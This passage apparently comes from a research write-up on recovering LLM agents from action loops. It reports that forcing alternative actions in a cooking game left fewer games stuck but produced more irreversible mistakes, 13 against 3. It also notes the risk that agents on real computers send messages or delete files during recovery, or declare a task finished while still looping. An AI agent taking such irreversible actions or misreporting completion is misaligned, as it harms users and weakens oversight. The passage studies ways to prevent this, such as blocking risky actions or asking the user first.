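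A forced alternative can also do damage that the loop would not have done. In the cooking game, Jev got stuck until the step limit in 43 of 100 games and lost 3 through an irreversible mistake, such as ruining an ingredient. With forced alternatives, it got stuck in 21 games but lost 13 through irreversible mistakes. Some of these losses may have happened because the agent got further into the game and had more chances to make a mistake.

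The risk is greater on a real computer, where the action that replaces a harmless repeated click may send a message or delete a file. CANDID prevents the agent from declaring the task finished while it is recovering from a loop. A harness could also block sending, deleting and buying during recovery, or ask the user first.
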